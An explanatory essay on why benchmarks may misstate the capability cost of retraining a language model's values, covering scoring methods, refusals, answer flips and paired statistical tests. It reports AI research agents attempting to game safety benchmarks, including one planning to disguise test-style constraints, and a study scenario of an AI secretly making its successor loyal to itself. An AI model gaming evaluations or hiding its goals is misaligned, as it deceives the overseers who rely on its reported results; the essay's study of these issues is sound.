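# Why standard benchmarks may misstate the capability cost of changing a model's values

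## Changing a model's values and testing what it costs

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, developers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts text from the internet and other large collections well. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues whatever text it receives. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's base model GPT-3, when asked for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, produced three more story assignments.

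Everything developers do after that is called post-training. Most of it is fine-tuning, further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Companies fine-tune their own models before release, and anyone with the hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights.

A value change is any retraining or editing meant to alter what a model refuses, favours or endorses, as opposed to what it knows. Fine-tuning meant to teach a model medicine or a programming language is not a value change.

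The best-known way to change a model's values is to train it on human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write good responses to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked batches of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to push the language model towards responses that the reward model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT. Many newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

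Developers can also write down a set of principles and have a language model compare or revise responses against them, which saves a lot of human labelling. Others change what a model refuses. InstructGPT mostly did what users asked even where harm could follow, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps its greatest limitation, and later developers added refusals through further training. Hobbyists have removed these refusals from open-weight models and published the results. Still others retrain a model to lean left or right politically, or to lean less. A model's politics can also shift unintentionally. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites earlier work in which preference training pulled models' opinions towards those of particular groups.

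Anyone who changes a model's values will want to know what else the change did to the model. The capability cost of the change is any ability to do tasks that the model loses as a result.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is an older name for part of this, meaning the capability a model loses when it is trained to be helpful, honest or harmless. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described a general concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones, and ran an early test of it at the AI company Anthropic. They used a mild intervention, placing a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant before each task. In some runs, they trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there. On two tests of Python programming, models with 13 and 52 billion weights scored better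 with the prompt, while smaller ones scored worse. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly for models of all sizes, but changing the layout of the questions had a much larger effect. Askell and colleagues warned that heavier interventions might still reduce capability.

InstructGPT was a heavier intervention. Contractors preferred the largest version to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, but InstructGPT scored well below GPT-3 on several public language tests. Ouyang and colleagues worried that such losses would give people a reason to use the unaligned model. To counter them, they mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, with eight pretraining examples for every training episode, so that each update towards the reward also pulled the model back towards predicting text. Increasing the penalty for straying from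 the starting model did not work. Even a penalty 100 times the usual size failed to restore the lost scores on their smallest model.

The results below are for the largest model, which has 175 billion weights. "Few-shot" means the prompt contained worked examples, and "zero-shot" means it contained none.

| Test | GPT-3 | After preference training | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
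| SQuADv2, reading comprehension, few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic, zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English translation, few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues, zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE, whether one statement follows from another, zero-shot | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

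The remedy appears to eliminate the loss on SQuADv2 when the prompt includes worked examples, but without them a loss of more than four points remains. DROP scores barely recovered, and RTE scores had risen before the remedy was applied.

Some of the fall on DROP may reflect a change in how the model phrases its answers rather than a loss of reading ability. DROP scores a response by its word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points while understanding the passage as well as before. The scores alone don't show how much of the fall is due to phrasing.

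### Benchmarks and how they are marked

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Six appear again and again in work on value changes:

- MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test set proper holds 14,079 of them.
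- GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with web access. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field scored 65 percent and skilled outsiders 34. Developers mostly report a harder subset of 198 questions, GPQA Diamond.
- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems in words, each needing several steps and ending in a number. It comes from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
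- IFEval tests obedience to instructions, with roughly 500 prompts whose demands a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.
- TruthfulQA asks 817 short-answer questions that invite a popular falsehood, for instance whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A multiple-choice version exists too.
- Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very hard academic questions, most with a short answer and the rest multiple-choice.

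Evaluators score these tests in two different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues give this sample question: how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100? The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23.

Under likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing. The evaluator gives it the question and the options, followed by the word "Answer:", and reads the probability of each of the four letters as the next token. Suppose the correct answer is B, and B gets 30 percent, A gets 25, and C and D get 5 each. The item counts as correct because B has the highest probability of the four. The other 35 percent may be on tokens that would have begun a long explanation or an apology, but it doesn't affect the score. Where the options are phrases instead of letters, the evaluator adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each phrase, given the question, and picks the phrase with the highest total.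 Long phrases tend to have lower totals simply because of their length, so some evaluators divide each total by the phrase's length. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe these and several other variants in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. They maintain the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks.

Under generative scoring, the model writes a response that a person or program must mark. For the same question, "B", "76", "seventy-six" and a page of working that ends in 76 can all be correct. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem of the field. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings agree are the models being tested. Evaluators work around this by requiring an exact match with a reference answer, running a checking program, using another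 model to grade the response, or paying people to read it.

The choice between the two methods depends partly on the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes likelihood scoring as more common for pretrained models, which lack a question-and-answer format, and exact match as standard after post-training. Many companies also sell access to a model without revealing its probabilities, so outsiders can only score the answers it generates. Likelihood scoring is still regularly used for multiple-choice tests. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) uses it for those tests and has the models write answers only on generative tasks. A few researchers use both methods. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) scored the same prompts both ways because generated answers are noisy and depend heavily on the exact wording of the prompt.

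Ouyang and colleagues also used both methods, and the large drops all came on tests where the model wrote its answer. Scores on HellaSwag and RTE, which they graded by likelihood, fell slightly or rose. This pattern could be chance, since the tests were few and very different from one another.

### The before-and-after comparison

To find the capability cost, nearly everyone runs the same benchmark on the original and the changed model and subtracts:

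measured cost = score before − score after

A positive number means that the score fell. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, averaging the score over MMLU, IFEval, GSM8K, a science exam called ARC-Challenge and a programming test called HumanEval. They trained two open-weight models on a public set of human preferences about harmlessness. The average for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 76.86 to 71.44, a drop of 5.42 points. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it fell from 81.52 to 80.03, a drop of 1.49 points. If the average is reliable, the same data did more than three times as much damage to the Llama model as to the Qwen model.

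Subtracting the changed model's score from the original model's score gives the true capability cost only if the test is sensitive to the loss, covers the abilities that the change affected, and treats refusals (responses that decline the task) the same way in both runs, and if neither model has been trained for the test. Each of these conditions can fail in ordinary practice.

A benchmark can't show much loss of ability in a model that already scores near chance. Random guessing earns 25 percent on MMLU, and the 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 scored 26.0, so a change that destroyed the model's abilities could have lowered its score by only one point. Scores can also change without any loss of ability. Biderman and colleagues ran ARC-Challenge with two common styles of prompt. Mistral-7B scored 50.1 percent with the first and 72.4 with the second, while Falcon-7B did better with the first,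 40.2 against 25.9. Using the same prompt before and after a value change is the minimum, but it may not be enough, since the change could alter which style suits the model.

Public language tests already covered InstructGPT's uses poorly. They mostly test classification and question answering, which made up about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers used the models for, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57 percent. A poor choice of test can even reverse the apparent effect of post-training. Shapira and colleagues compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained counterparts predicted people's choices in games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons on bargaining and other multi-round games, but the post-trained models won by about four to one on single-round games. An evaluator who used only the multi-round games would conclude that post-training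 made the models worse at prediction, while one who used only the single-round games would conclude the opposite.

Refusals complicate capability comparisons because benchmarks score them differently. TruthfulQA can give a refusal full marks, but a mathematics test gives it none, so a model that starts declining questions it could have solved will appear to have lost ability. When Ouyang and colleagues told their models to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the share of true responses rose from 43.8 percent for GPT-3 to 94.4 percent after preference training (without the pretraining mix). The share of responses that were both true and informative rose from 24.2 to 58.8 percent.

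A model can be trained on test questions by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues collected the MMLU questions from free online sources, and copies can easily end up in training data, which is called contamination. If the fine-tuning data contains them, the changed model's score rises and hides some of the real capability loss. If the original model memorised answers during pretraining and fine-tuning disrupts that memory, the score falls even though the model never had the skill being tested. Developers may also tune models for a benchmark deliberately, since published evaluations serve as advertisements, according to Biderman and colleagues.

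The measured capability loss can be too high or too low, and opposite errors can cancel. A model that has become worse at arithmetic but learned to end every response with a bare number might get the same GSM8K score as before.

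## Three views of what the scores show

People draw different conclusions from the same before-and-after scores. Some take the scores more or less at face value and conclude that, because they change little, changing a model's values does little harm to its capabilities. Others think the tests miss most of the damage. Still others think much of the reported damage isn't real, because a benchmark can mark a refusal or an unexpected layout the same way as a wrong answer. These positions can overlap, since someone can consistently believe that the tests miss some real losses and that some of the reported losses aren't real.

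### The cost is small

Changing a model's values usually takes a tiny fraction of the amount of text used in pretraining. So little training might plausibly change which of many possible ways of responding the model uses, without erasing what it knows. On this view, InstructGPT's losses came from an early method, and mixing ordinary text into the training already reversed a good part of them. Several newer results are consistent with this view.

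The most favourable results come from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve fields including health, law and engineering. One conversation might call for correcting an unsupported medical claim, another for rolling out a risky firmware update in stages. Each had its own criteria for a good response. The researchers then trained two copies of a model with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computing for each. One copy got OpenAI's standard training mix. The other got that mix with 5 percent replaced by the new conversations, where it was rewarded for responses that met the criteria.

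This changed the model's behaviour a good deal. On fresh conversations of the same kind the score rose from 0.406 to 0.607, and the model beat its counterpart on 44 of 53 other tests of honesty, safety and health advice. Its scores on tests of ability were higher too:

| Test | Standard mix | 5 percent replaced | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
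| HMMT, competition mathematics | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, realistic software engineering | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

These numbers compare two retrained models, not one model before and after retraining. If the standard mix itself does some harm, both models share that harm, and the difference between their scores does not show it.

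It is also unclear why training on conversations about fairness and medication would make a model seven points better at software engineering. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a control model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness, and its values did not improve significantly. Their capability table doesn't include the control, so the seven points could come from the conversations, the reward or ordinary variation between training runs. If training runs vary that much, the variation could just as easily hide a real loss of capability.

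The retrained model's refusal rate in everyday chat also rose, from 1.5 to 2.7 percent, which Jagadeesh and colleagues call a meaningful relative increase. Tests of science, mathematics and programming would hardly register this change.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier in training. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they included synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. They then tested the models on scenarios with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. On scenarios that matched the added documents, the ordinary base model picked the bad option 45 percent of the time, and the model trained with the documents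 picked it 9 percent of the time. On scenarios without matching documents, the rate fell from 40 percent to 6 percent.

Tice and colleagues tried adding the documents throughout training, only in its last tenth, or in a short extra stage at the end. They then gave all the models the same post-training and ran seven tests of ability.

| Test | No added documents | Throughout | Last tenth | Extra stage |
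|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA, recall of facts | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| CUTE, spelling and characters | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

Tice and colleagues conclude from the average that the loss of capability is minimal, and they describe MMLU and IFEval scores as largely consistent. That description is fair for IFEval, but MMLU scores fell by six points in two of the three versions. The PIQA result looks worse still, because each question has two options and guessing scores 50 percent. Adding documents throughout training reduced the model's lead over guessing from 16 points to 5.

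They do offer a reason to think the true loss of capability is smaller. Most of the pretraining text came from DCLM, a public collection whose makers had tuned it on benchmarks including MMLU, ARC-Easy, GSM8K and PIQA. Adding almost any other text might lower those four scores. Every fall of more than two points in the table is on one of the four, which fits this explanation. But PopQA scores were already too low to fall much, and the post-training that all the models shared may have determined their IFEval scores. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, which was too much for Tice and colleagues to repeat the runs and measure how much the scores vary by chance.

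Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested value changes in bulk. At Anthropic, they set up AI agents, running on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8, to devise ways of retraining small open-weight models against ten failings, among them deception, leaking private information and caving in to a user's mistaken belief. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and got back a score for each of several safety benchmarks:

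share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that behaved well on 40 percent of items before the change and 70 percent after it has closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which drops to zero if the score on any one benchmark doesn't improve.

Chen and colleagues treated ability only as pass or fail. They ran MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval on each retrained model, and rejected the method if the model's 95 percent confidence interval on any of them lay entirely below the original's. Because a method passes if the intervals overlap, it could pass despite a loss of about six points on a test of 1,000 questions with scores near 50 percent.

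For all ten failings, the top method also improved behaviour on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Very little training can be enough to improve behaviour. In a later experiment, an agent running on another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, after which it scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent.

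So some value changes barely reduce capability, at least as measured by MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval. A typical value change may reduce it more, because the researchers discarded the changes that did the most harm. Some proposals by experienced human researchers also failed the capability check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they didn't measure. The agents also had an incentive to game the tests. Of the 39 attempts at cheating that the researchers caught and excluded, 10 involved training data that copied a benchmark's format. One agent planned to describe constraints modelled on IFEval's as generic ones.

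All of these changes were meant to make models safer or more honest. The best-documented political case concerns which topics a model will discuss. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, as approaching the leading reasoning models at much lower cost. The model avoids topics that the Chinese government censors. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version it had retrained to discuss them. Perplexity claims on the model's page, *R1 1776*, that it performed on par with the original on several benchmarks and that the change did not affect its core reasoning.

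The article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports some of the figures, all of which come from Perplexity. Raters judged that the original model censored its answers to about 85 percent of roughly 1,000 sensitive prompts, and that the retrained model censored none. The two models scored within a few tenths of a percent of each other on MMLU, DROP and the mathematics test MATH-500. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the score fell from 80.96 to 79.8 percent, a difference of about a third of one problem.

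An outside test at first contradicted them. In *This model performs worse in complex problems compared to the DeepSeek R1*, sszymczyk, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reported running both models on lineage-bench, a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists who is whose ancestor or descendant, and the model must work out how two of the people are related. The retrained model did as well as the original on small family trees and far worse on large ones. Its reasoning began normally and then broke down into stray capitals, missing spaces and misspelt words.

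A member of Perplexity's staff first suspected the tester's settings, then confirmed a fault in the company's own serving system. On a copy that worked properly, the staff member got 77.5 percent on the largest puzzles, about the same as the original model. After the repair, fairydreaming published new scores in *lineage-bench* and attributed the old ones to the fault.

| People in the puzzle | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776, faulty service | R1 1776, after the repair |
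|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96.5 | 98.0 | 96.5 |
| 16 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
| 32 | 94.5 | 67.5 | 93.5 |
| 64 | 78.0 | 20.5 | 85.0 |

With 128 people in the puzzle, sszymczyk later found almost no difference between the models, so Perplexity's claim held up on a test the company hadn't chosen. But the middle column shows that a benchmark of only the smaller puzzles would have missed a fault bad enough to garble the model's text.

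R1 1776 is also an example of only one kind of political change, retraining a model to discuss forbidden topics. Retraining a model to lean left or right might have different effects. None of the four public benchmarks focuses on history or politics, where the retraining changed the answers most.

Someone who thinks the capability loss is small can still point out that these projects differ in method, model size and the values at stake. A large general loss would have had to go undetected in tests of software engineering, competition mathematics and logic puzzles, as well as in multiple-choice questions. I'd put more weight on this variety than on any single table, but the loss is not always small. The preference data that Kim and colleagues used lowered one model's scores by more than five points on average.

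### The cost is larger than the scores show

A benchmark score is a count of correct answers, and the count can stay the same while the answers change. If a value change turns 80 right answers wrong and 80 wrong answers right on a test of 1,000 questions, the score stays the same, but the model has changed its answer to at least 160 questions. Anyone who relied on it for the 80 it no longer gets right is worse off.

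Benchmark scoring can also be coarse. Likelihood scoring doesn't measure whether a model can sustain an argument over several pages or notice which of ten facts matters most. Changing a model's values mostly affects how it writes and what it brings up, which likelihood scoring also doesn't measure.

Standard benchmarks may also test the wrong tasks. A value change should do the most harm on tasks where values guide the work, such as drafting a speech for a position the model has learned to disfavour, writing dialogue for a cruel character, giving a blunt opinion of a weak business plan or estimating the chance that a war breaks out. These tasks have little in common with the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. If a model's GSM8K score would stay level whether or not it had become worse at these tasks, a level score is no evidence that it hasn't.

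I find most persuasive the argument that developers choose their training methods partly by using the same few benchmarks they later report. They drop or repair a method that lowers MMLU scores, but keep one that makes the model's prose duller or its forecasts too optimistic, because their benchmark scores haven't changed. After a few rounds of this, even if everyone acts in good faith, stable scores reflect the selection as much as the harmlessness of value changes.

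The weakness of this position is that no number of tests can disprove it, since the loss could always be on one that nobody has run. To support the claim, its proponents have to name a task in advance and then find the loss there.

They also need to explain why severe damage in one area would leave no trace elsewhere, given that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. They could answer that this pattern comes from comparing models that developers trained in broadly similar ways, and that it may not hold for a change aimed at one kind of behaviour.

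### The cost is smaller than the scores show

Refusals alone can make a capability loss look larger than it is. Suppose a model would get 80 of 100 chemistry questions right before a value change. Afterward, it refuses five of them, four of which it would have answered correctly, and answers the rest as before. Its score falls to 76, even though its ability in chemistry hasn't changed.

Format can have the same effect, as it may have had on InstructGPT's DROP scores. The test set-up can also be faulty. An evaluator may cut off long responses too early, use a prompt layout that the model wasn't trained on, or test the model through a broken service, as happened with R1 1776.

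These errors probably don't cancel out, because there are many ways to garble a correct answer and few ways to accidentally fix a wrong one. Evaluators also tend to choose prompts and settings while working with the original model, then reuse them on the changed model. This keeps the comparison consistent but can favour the original.

If this diagnosis is right, lost points should come back when evaluators help the model, for example by stating the required format more clearly, showing a few worked examples or finding a setting in which it doesn't refuse. If one extra sentence in the prompt restores the score, the model clearly still had the ability, but if it takes thousands of training examples, the evaluator may have taught the skill again.

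A refusal leaves the user without an answer, even when the model could have written one. But refusals and lost knowledge need different remedies. A developer can narrow the refusals if a model declines harmless chemistry questions, but has to retrain the model on chemistry if it has lost that knowledge.

The point about format is weaker than the point about refusals, because following a requested format is also an ability. If the prompt asks for only a number and the model writes a paragraph, the model has become worse at following instructions. The lower score is purely a scoring error only if the prompt didn't specify a format.

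### Whether a value change has one cost

The views so far disagree about how much capability a model loses when its values are changed. Another possible view is that no such amount exists until someone specifies what the model is for.

The results of Tice and colleagues are a good illustration. When they added their documents in the last tenth of training, the GSM8K score rose by two points and the PIQA score fell by eight. Let each ability *i* have a weight *w* for how much a given use depends on it, with the weights adding up to 1. Then:

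cost for a use = sum over *i* of *w*ᵢ × (score beforeᵢ − score afterᵢ)

For a mathematics tutor that depends 80 percent on GSM8K skills and 20 percent on IFEval skills, the capability cost is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 0 = −1.6 points, which is a gain. For a household assistant that depends 80 percent on PIQA skills and 20 percent on IFEval skills, it is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 points. The published average falls by two points, which matches neither result. That average weights the seven tests equally, and few real uses depend on them equally.

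People sometimes disagree about whether a difference in scores is a loss. Jagadeesh and colleagues instructed their models to act as a misleading, overconfident medical adviser. Across five health and mental-health tests, the average score of the model with the standard training mix fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell only from 0.455 to 0.336, so it played the part less fully. A hospital would count that as an improvement, but a lecturer who wants examples of terrible advice for medical students to critique would have a worse tool.

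This argument applies only when a value change has mixed effects. If a model becomes worse at everything, every way of weighting the tests shows a loss, and users will disagree only about its size. Mixed effects seem to be common. InstructGPT lost points on some tests and gained them on others, and the ranking of the models that Shapira and colleagues compared depended on the type of game.

### Questions that evidence can answer

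Whether to sum up the cost in one number is partly a matter of what people need the number for. Most of the rest of the disagreement turns on questions of fact:

- Can multiple-choice scores stay level while a model's behaviour changes a great deal? If they can, a level MMLU score is weak evidence that a value change was cheap.
- Do value changes harm abilities that the usual tests don't cover, such as forecasting or open-ended writing? Clear losses there would mean that the standard scores understate the cost. Clean results on tasks that sceptics had named in advance would strengthen the case that it is small.
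- How many points do refusals add or take away, and on which tests?
- Hobbyists and companies publish community fine-tunes, modified versions of other developers' open-weight models, and public leaderboards rank them. When such a model scores differently from the original, how much of the gap is due to the value change, and how much to the test settings, a technical fault or contamination?
- Does the lost performance return once a model is willing to attempt the task and does its best? If it usually does, many reported costs are about willingness. If it doesn't, the model has lost the ability.

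## Why multiple-choice scores hardly move when behaviour does

Multiple-choice scores can stay level while a model's behaviour changes a great deal, and much of the reason lies in how evaluators mark them. Take a four-option MMLU question whose right answer is B. Likelihood scoring gives the mark if B is the most probable of the four letters, however narrow its lead. Suppose a value change shifts the probabilities like this (the numbers are invented):

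| Next token | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| B (right) | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The correct answer, B, is the most probable option both before and after the change, so the model gets the mark both times. A user might well notice the difference, because chat programs often pick each token at random in proportion to its probability. The model would then open with B about 55 times in 100 before the change and 40 times in 100 after it. The score only changes once A overtakes B. It may also not reflect a large improvement. If B rose from 0.10 to 0.35 on a question where A stood at 0.40, the model would still get nothing.

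Likelihood scoring compares only the four answer letters, so it ignores the last row of the table. Suppose a model has learned to refuse the question and puts a probability of 0.97 on "I", the first word of "I can't help with that". If the correct answer, B, has 0.02 and the other three letters share the remaining 0.01, B is still the top letter. In conversation this model would refuse about 97 times in 100, but under likelihood scoring it gets the same score as a model that always answers correctly.

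Evaluators tolerate this partly because the method takes little compute. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that marking a multiple-choice question by likelihood takes at most one pass through the model per option, while a written answer takes one pass per token, and answers usually have many more tokens than there are options.

### Top letters and written answers

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's most probable answer letter matches the answer it writes. They gave MMLU to six early chat models, told them to reply with a single letter, and used an existing classifier to identify the option each written reply chose.

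| Model | Questions where the two differ | Score from written answers | Score from top letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3 | 65.9 |

The two methods' total scores agree much more closely than their individual answers. On Mistral 7B v0.1, the methods picked different options for about one question in seven, yet their scores differ by less than a point. On the smallest Llama model, they picked different options for more than half the questions, yet their scores are only six points apart.

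Refusals account for some of the disagreement between the answer letter a model rates most probable and the answer it writes. When asked to write its answers, the smallest Llama model refused every question in moral scenarios, one of MMLU's 57 subjects, and so scored zero. It still got some of those questions right when scored on its most probable letter. On 414 survey questions about public issues, it refused about half the time.

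Likelihood scoring can also understate what a model can do. All six models scored higher on their written answers than on the letters they ranked most likely. Wang and colleagues found the worst mismatches in models with heavy conversational or safety training, the kind of training many value changes add. If a value change teaches a model to open with a pleasantry, the ranking of the letters may become less informative, and the score can fall without any loss of knowledge. The prompt can also easily sway the top letter. When it contained a sample answer of "C", the largest Llama model's top letter was C on about 85 percent of the survey questions, against 32 percent under a plain instruction to start with a letter. Its written choices were spread more evenly.

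These models are several generations old, but researchers still act on the finding. *Look at the Text* (2024) followed it up by altering the questions, and found that written answers changed less than the model's top-ranked letters unless the two already agreed. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models can tell how their own weights are stored, adds up the log-probabilities of each complete answer instead of looking at the first token, and cites the mismatch as its reason. That removes one source of error, but it still gives credit to a model that would refuse to answer.

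A better remedy is to score both ways at once. *TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark on traditional Chinese medicine, takes a written answer and the top-ranked answer letter from the same short reply, and treats the gap between the two scores as a formatting failure rather than ignorance. Anyone testing a value change could do this for both models with almost no extra work. If only the written score fell, the retraining would most likely have changed how the model replies. A fall in both scores would suggest lost knowledge.

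### Answer flips

The best-known evidence that a model's answers can change while its scores barely move comes from compression, which makes a model cheaper to run, usually by storing each weight in fewer bits. Developers defend compression much as they defend value changes, by showing that benchmark scores hardly moved. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six compression schemes on seven benchmarks. Scores stayed within 2 points of the original model's, but up to 13.6 percent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

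The MMLU test set that evaluators usually run has 14,042 questions. Suppose a value change turns 5 percent of all the answers from right to wrong and another 5 percent from wrong to right. That is 702 questions each way, so the score stays the same even though 1,404 answers have changed. This count leaves out answers that moved from one wrong option to another. When Dutta and colleagues included those, the number of flips on MMLU rose by 43 percent, which here would mean about 2,000 changed answers.

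Dutta and colleagues explain why gains come close to losses by noting that the top option leads the runner-up by less when a model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. This helps offset the fact that, on a four-option question, only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right, while any change to a right answer makes it wrong. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, the lead averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Under one 4-bit scheme, 5.0 percent of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2 percent of the wrong ones.

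At those rates, a model that gets 60 percent of the questions right loses 3.0 points from right answers that become wrong. It also changes its wrong answers on another 5.3 percent of the questions, and if a third to a half of the new answers are right, it gains 1.8 to 2.6 points. Its score falls by 0.4 to 1.2 points, although 8.3 percent of its answers have changed.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, traced the same mechanism token by token, in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open-weight models. Her preferred measure is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

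total variation = ½ × sum over tokens of |probability before − probability after|

For the invented question at the start of this section, total variation is ½ × (0.05 + 0.15 + 0 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.15. Averaged over a whole text, total variation nearly equalled the share of positions where the top token changed, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average shift of 0.15 would therefore change the top token at roughly 15 percent of positions. These changes happen where two tokens were nearly tied, and at those positions compression reduced the leading token's margin almost exactly as often as it increased it.

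A value change may not produce the same even split as compression. Compression acts like noise, whereas a value change pushes answers in a particular direction, such as towards the more cautious option, so the right answers it creates may not offset the ones it destroys. An unchanged score can't rule out balanced flips, but they shouldn't be assumed.

A compressed model is supposed to be a copy of the original, so every flipped answer is a defect. But a developer who retrains a model to have different values wants it to respond differently, at least on some questions. Many flips on questions about morals or politics might be what the developer intended, while the same number on chemistry questions would be harder to explain.

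Dutta and colleagues concede that the score may be enough if the model's real work closely resembles the benchmark. To examine other kinds of work, they tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge. Compressed models with many flips wrote significantly worse replies than the originals. Answers also flipped more often on problems that need several steps. Two of the compression settings flipped between 12 and 30 percent of the answers on GSM8K, but only 2 to 4 percent on a trivia test.

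### Sampling error and paired tests

A small loss can also disappear in sampling error. A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone might have asked, and a model would score a little differently on another sample. If it gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of the score is

standard error = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

For a score of 70 percent, the standard error is 0.4 points on MMLU's 14,042 questions and 3.3 points on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so a GPQA Diamond score of 70 is compatible with a true rate between about 64 and 76.

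If an evaluator treats two scores as independent, the difference between them has a larger standard error than either score, because both errors contribute. That standard error is about 0.55 points on MMLU and 4.6 on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA figure is roughly the size of the gain that Jagadeesh and colleagues reported on that benchmark for their beneficial-traits model, though their own interval was narrower.

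But the scores aren't independent, since both models answer the same questions. McNemar's test therefore uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the value change had no overall effect on accuracy, either model should be equally likely to be the one that got each of these questions right, like a coin toss. The test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

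Consider two changed models that each lose ten questions on GPQA Diamond, a fall of 5.1 points:

| | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with few flips | 14 | 4 | 10 | about 3 in 100 |
| Model with many flips | 34 | 24 | 10 | about 24 in 100 |

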